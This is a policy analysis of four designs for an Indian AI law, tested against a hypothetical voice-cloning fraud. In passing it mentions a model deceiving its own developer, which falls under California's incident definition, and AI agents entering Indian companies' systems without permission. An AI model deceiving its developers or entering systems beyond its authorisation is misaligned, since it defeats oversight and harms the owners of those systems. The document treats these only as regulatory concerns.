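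The finished paper should make it easier to judge the ministry's explanation that advances in frontier models caused the delay. The extra weeks were probably useful if the paper deals in detail with AI agents, incident reports and the testing of frontier models. If it covers only the subjects Vaishnaw listed on 8 October, the explanation will look like a poor excuse.

The government could also skip the paper, since no law requires one. It banned online money games without consulting the public on the bill. The bill passed quickly, but a year later the new gaming authority had received 201 complaints and registered no games, according to Business Standard. A serious AI-assisted attack on an Indian bank or power company could create the same pressure to legislate within days, and the people who must comply with the law would then see its text only when it reached Parliament.

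## What form an Indian AI law could take

India could regulate AI in at least four ways. It could extend the IT Act and the IT Rules. It could pass one law for every sector, with stricter duties for riskier systems, as the EU and South Korea have done. It could regulate only the developers of frontier models, as California and New York have done. Or it could pass a short Act that creates a regulator and makes industry codes enforceable. The government has not chosen a design, and it could combine them.

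### One fraud as a test case

Suppose a company with twelve employees and no office in India downloads an open-weight speech model, adapts it and sells access to a website that can copy any voice from a ten-second recording. A fraudster in India uses the site to copy a man's voice from a video, then phones the man's mother in that voice, says he has had an accident and begs for money. She sends ₹3 lakh (300,000 rupees) from her account at an Indian bank. The money passes through a stranger's account and disappears within the hour.

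The fraudster has already broken Section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation with up to three years in prison. If the mother quickly calls 1930, the national cyber fraud helpline, banks may be able to freeze the money. Otherwise she will probably bear the loss, because the Reserve Bank's 2017 rules protect customers from payments they did not authorise, and she authorised this one. In February 2026 the Reserve Bank proposed compensating victims of small frauds, but only up to ₹25,000.

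An AI law could therefore help her by making the fraud harder to commit or by making someone else pay for it.

### Amending the IT Act and IT Rules

MeitY can add to intermediaries' duties through rules, but the IT Act does not let it use rules to create a new offence, a large fine or a regulator. To put duties on AI developers that are not intermediaries, Parliament would have to amend the Act to define developers and deployers and let MeitY make rules for them.

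CERT-In's existing power under Section 70B reaches further than safe harbour. It can give directions to companies and "any other person", and anyone who disobeys can face a year in prison or a fine of up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees). CERT-In could probably use this power to require reports when an AI agent enters an Indian system, even if the victim hasn't noticed. Within weeks, that would address the clearest gap exposed by the October incidents.

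In the fraud case, the website's own system makes the audio, so the website may not be an intermediary. If a court decided it was one, its owner would have to start each clip with an audible disclosure, which the fraudster could cut off. An amended Act could instead require the owner to check that the speaker has agreed, for instance by asking for a live recording of a randomly chosen sentence. Parliament would also have to add fines and a right to compensation, because losing safe harbour matters little to a company that nobody in India can easily sue.

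This is the quickest design, and officials already know the Act. But Parliament wrote it around electronic records and the services that carry them, so each new kind of AI harm would need another addition. Rules for a hospital's diagnostic software would fit awkwardly beside rules for social networks.

### One law with risk levels: the European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or borrowers. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and assess the system before selling it. A company that uses the system has lighter duties, such as monitoring it. Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools mainly have to disclose that AI is involved. Penalties range from 1% to 7% of a company's global turnover, according to The Daily Star's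 *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*, which cites Reuters.

Much of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on sale before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. If India adopted a similar clause, a welfare database like Telangana's could run unchanged for years.

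EU legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow work by national governments. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated on 21 October, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the July changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. Delay does not lighten the duties, but it spares companies from having to meet requirements that nobody has yet explained. India could avoid this problem by starting each duty a fixed period after the regulator publishes the relevant test.

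The EU also softened a duty related to skilling, which interests Vaishnaw. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, because legislators decided the stricter duty was too much of a burden on small firms.

The EU made some duties stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the sale of AI systems intended to make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a general tool if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its maker has no reasonable safeguards. Open-source developers are not exempt, but what they must do after someone gets around a safeguard depends partly on how they released the system.

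The ban does not cover voices, but India could use the same structure for voice cloning, because a website that copies any voice without checking consent makes impersonation just as foreseeable. A provider could then face a penalty for selling the tool without safeguards, even if no one proved that the provider knew about a particular fraud.

### One law with risk levels: South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers only high-impact AI, the safety of the most powerful models and transparency for generative AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, high-impact uses include lending, hiring and assessing schoolchildren, and the government can add others by decree. The Act also gives the country's AI Safety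 Institute a basis in law, according to the table of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), whereas India's institute has none.

South Korea's penalties are small. The science ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about US$21,000) for failing to notify users about AI, appoint a required local agent or obey an order, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). India's privacy law allows fines more than a thousand times as large. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim says that failing to give advance notice can bring a fine, while failing to label brings an order to correct the fault. Press reports, including The Daily Star's, often describe the fine as a direct penalty for missing labels. A company that breaks the high-impact rules can also be fined only if it ignores an order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026).

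The South Korean ministry is not imposing most fines for now. It has promised a grace period of at least a year, with exceptions for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry can still order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which may worry a large company more than the fine.

At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, a lawyer described a gap in South Korea's Act that matters for Indian banks (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). The Act covers companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own software to assess loan applicants could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally, so it need not tell applicants about the software. At the same event, a researcher for South Korea's parliament said that the Act dealt poorly with compensation and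 with the division of responsibility between developers and operators. An Indian draft could avoid the gap by covering anyone who uses AI to make a decision about a person.

According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the country's general AI law, the Basic Act, and other existing statutes before writing new ones. It made an exception for defence and security, which the Basic Act leaves out. India would probably also have to keep amending banking, health and labour law after passing an AI Act.

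### How the risk-level laws would treat the fraud

Under either model, the foreign website would have to mark its audio as synthetic. In the EU, tools on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to add a mark that software can read. The mother cannot see such a mark during a phone call, and her telephone company probably would not check for one. According to Chambers, South Korea's transparency duty applies to companies that provide AI services, not to their users. It would therefore not cover the fraudster, who would ignore it anyway.

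A bank that uses AI to detect fraud would have few new duties under a law like the EU's AI Act, which treats credit scoring as high-risk but expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud. The exception makes it easier for banks to adopt such software, but the Act therefore does not require the software to work well.

The mother could not recover her money under either law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data. Money sent to a fraudster is a purely financial loss, which these rules leave to national law.

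### A law for frontier developers

California and New York regulate the small number of companies that train the most powerful models. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above US$500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report the most serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to US$1 million for each violation.

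New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. As amended, it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to US$3 million for repeat violations. A federal challenge could still overturn either law, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

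The threshold would exclude almost every Indian developer. In a well-run cluster, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Even if all 10,000 GPUs that India plans to add were H100s, they would need to train a single model for about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ calculations. An Indian copy of the law would therefore regulate mainly American and Chinese companies. Indian start-ups would welcome that, though the US government might not.

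American developers would have little extra work, since they already write most of these documents for California. How much the law helped India would depend on how it defined an incident. California's definition covers deaths and injuries linked to stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases where a model deceives its own developer. The agents' reading of Indian companies' business records in 2026 would probably not count. An Indian definition should include any case in which a developer learns that its model entered someone's system without permission.

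Under this design, nobody in the mother's case would have a duty to act or pay. Speech-cloning models need far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and her loss is far below what California counts as a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over US$1 billion in damage.

### A regulator and enforceable codes

Under the fourth design, Parliament would write only the main duties, the penalties and the powers of a regulator. Industry would draft codes with the details, and the regulator would approve them, send them back or write its own. This comes closest to Vaishnaw's wish for companies to take primary responsibility, while giving the government a way to punish those that do not.

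Australia regulates online safety this way under a 2021 law. Industry bodies draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner registers them if they protect people well enough. In 2023 the commissioner rejected two drafts as too weak and wrote binding standards instead, which took effect in December 2024. The standards cover some AI image generators and sites that distribute AI models. A court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million on a company that breaks them.

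India's cable television rules are a small precedent for giving a voluntary code legal force without a new regulator. They forbid advertisements that break the advertising industry's own code. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can similarly accept promises from an individual company, make them binding and fine the company for breaking them.

Codes could deal with the mother's case in more detail than a statute. A code for voice tools could require a consent check. One for banks could require them to delay a large first payment to an unfamiliar account, and one for telephone companies could require them to warn customers about calls from disguised numbers. A bank that skipped the delay might then have to refund her. But industry is unlikely to include refunds in a code it drafts itself, so Parliament or the regulator would have to require them.

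| Design | Who must act in the fraud case | Who pays the customer | What the design misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT Act and IT Rules | The website, if the law covers it | Only the fraudster, unless Parliament adds a right to compensation | The phone call and the bank payment |
| Cross-sector law with risk levels | The website, which must mark its audio | Only the fraudster, if copied from the EU or South Korea | Purely financial losses, and marks that people on the phone cannot see |
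| Frontier law | Nobody | Only the fraudster | Small models and ordinary fraud |
| Regulator with codes | The website, telephone company and banks, if codes cover them | A bank or other company that breaks its code, if the Act provides for refunds | Foreign companies that ignore the code |

### Bills and proposals that already exist

In December 2025 Shrikant Shinde of the Shiv Sena, a party in the ruling coalition, introduced a deepfake bill in the Lok Sabha. It would require consent from anyone depicted in a deepfake, punish people who make malicious ones, and set up a task force. The fraudster would then commit an offence by cloning the voice, even if the mother hung up before paying, though the police would still have to find him or her.

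Bharti Pardhi of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party introduced a broader bill the same month. It would create an ethics committee, require developers to be open about their systems and check them for bias, and allow fines of up to ₹5 crore (50 million rupees). Neither bill is likely to pass, because Parliament has not enacted a bill from an individual member since 1970, but MeitY could still take wording from either bill.

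Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposed something closer to a combination of the EU and Californian approaches. Every AI system would need a risk classification of "operational", "systemic" or "existential", and every model that India developed or imported would need a national security report. Requiring these reports would be reasonable for a few frontier models, but it is unclear who the importer of an open-weight model would be, since thousands of people can download the same file. The proposal would also amend the "Digital India Act (2025)", which Parliament never passed.

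States have drafted their own legislation. In June 2025, Karnataka's government prepared a draft bill that proposed up to seven years in prison for posting fake news on social media and a state authority to keep such posts off the platforms. The draft shows how a bill aimed at deception can conflict with the Constitution.

### What the Constitution allows

Article 19 of the Constitution gives citizens freedom of speech and lists the grounds on which the state may restrict it. These include national security, public order, decency, defamation and incitement to an offence, but not falsehood. Parliament can punish someone who uses a fake voice to steal, because the offence is theft by deception, but it would have much more trouble defending a ban on every untrue video about a politician.

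A duty to prevent "harmful" AI output could also be struck down as too vague if the law does not define "harmful". In *Shreya Singhal*, the 2015 case that narrowed the takedown rules, the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or "menacing" messages. The judges found that nobody could tell in advance what those words covered.

Foreign companies have weaker free speech protection. When the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the Sahyog portal in September 2025, it held that X could not rely on Article 19, which protects only citizens. X's Indian users could still bring a case, so the government cannot avoid the free speech question by placing a duty only on foreign firms.

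Of the four designs, amendments to the IT Rules carry the most constitutional risk because they deal mainly with what people may post. A frontier law carries the least because it would require safety plans and reports from developers, though no Indian court appears to have decided whether publishing a model's parameters counts as speech.

Enforceable codes raise a separate problem, because Parliament can delegate details but not its basic lawmaking function. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down a Pondicherry tax law that adopted a Madras statute together with any changes Madras might make before the law took effect. An AI Act that automatically enforced whatever code an industry body wrote next year could face a similar objection. It would be safer if Parliament set out the duties and a public regulator approved each version of a code.

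### Sector regulators and the states

The Reserve Bank could probably do more for the mother than any of the four designs would. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether or not the fraudster used AI. The Reserve Bank already has power over payment systems and could write a similar rule without an AI Act. Banks would pass some of the cost on to other customers, and a few people might take less care.

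A general AI regulator would still have to share work with the Reserve Bank, SEBI and others. Such overlaps have caused delays in India before. After Reliance Jio complained that rival telephone companies had acted together against it, the competition regulator opened an investigation. In December 2018 the Supreme Court held that the competition regulator should have waited for the telecoms regulator to settle the technical questions. An AI Act could prevent similar disputes by naming the lead regulator for each regulated sector and having the new body supervise companies that have no sector regulator, such as makers of voice tools and companion chatbots.

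The EU's July amendment to the AI Act takes a more flexible approach to products, letting the European Commission waive particular requirements where a product safety law already gives equal protection. If India's law had a similar provision, a bank that met a strict Reserve Bank rule on AI could avoid a second audit on the same point.

Besides policing, the states can hear compensation claims of up to ₹5 crore through their top IT officials, under section 46 of the IT Act. In 2010 Tamil Nadu's official ordered ICICI Bank to pay ₹12.85 lakh (1.285 million rupees) to a customer who had lost money in an email scam, after finding that the bank had been careless. The mother could try this route now, though she would have to show a similar failure by her bank. Parliament could strengthen the process by setting deadlines and letting these officials hear claims against AI companies.

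A central law would be harder to apply to AI used by state governments. Because states are responsible for policing, a state could challenge national rules on how its police use facial recognition. The central government could avoid part of that dispute by attaching conditions to the money it gives states for such systems.

### Whether a new regulator could do the work

India has created technology regulators and then failed to staff them. The IT Act's appeals tribunal lost its chairperson in 2011 and did not get another before the government merged it into the telecoms tribunal in 2017. For six years, people who disagreed with a state official's decision had no working tribunal to appeal to.

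The regulator's workload would depend heavily on the design. A frontier law might cover ten or twenty companies, which a few dozen specialists could supervise. An Indian version of the EU's law could cover every employer that screens applicants with software and every lender that scores borrowers. Unless the regulator relied on companies' own assessments for most of them, it would need offices, inspectors and laboratories across the country. Under codes, industry would do the drafting, but the regulator would still need engineers good enough to recognise a weak draft.

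MeitY would need fewer new staff if it enforced an amended IT Act itself, but it would then be in charge of both promoting AI companies and punishing them.

### Reaching a company with no office in India

Indian law can formally cover a foreign website, because Section 75 of the IT Act extends the Act to offences committed abroad that involve a computer in India. South Korea's AI law also covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users there, according to the privacy association IAPP. Collecting a fine abroad is harder, since courts in most countries will not enforce another government's penalties.

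In 2022, for example, France fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million. It added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. When the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company called the decision unenforceable.

Countries often deal with this by requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative. South Korea's requirement applies to companies with total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. That covers OpenAI and Google but not a company with twelve employees. India could require a representative from any company that sells a high-risk tool to Indians, but a company willing to ignore the consent rule would probably ignore this requirement too.

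Blocking the website is more practical. The government's main blocking power, section 69A of the IT Act, covers grounds such as national security and public order, but not ordinary fraud. Parliament solved a similar problem in its 2025 ban on online money games, which lets the government block the sites and forbids banks from processing payments to them. An AI Act could apply the same measures to tools that repeatedly ignore orders, after a hearing and with a right of appeal. It could also require app stores and cloud companies with Indian offices to stop distributing such tools.

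A fraudster can get around a block by using a virtual private network, or by running the open-weight model on a laptop, where no regulator can reach it. But the telephone company that connected the call and the banks that moved the money are in India and could lose their licences.
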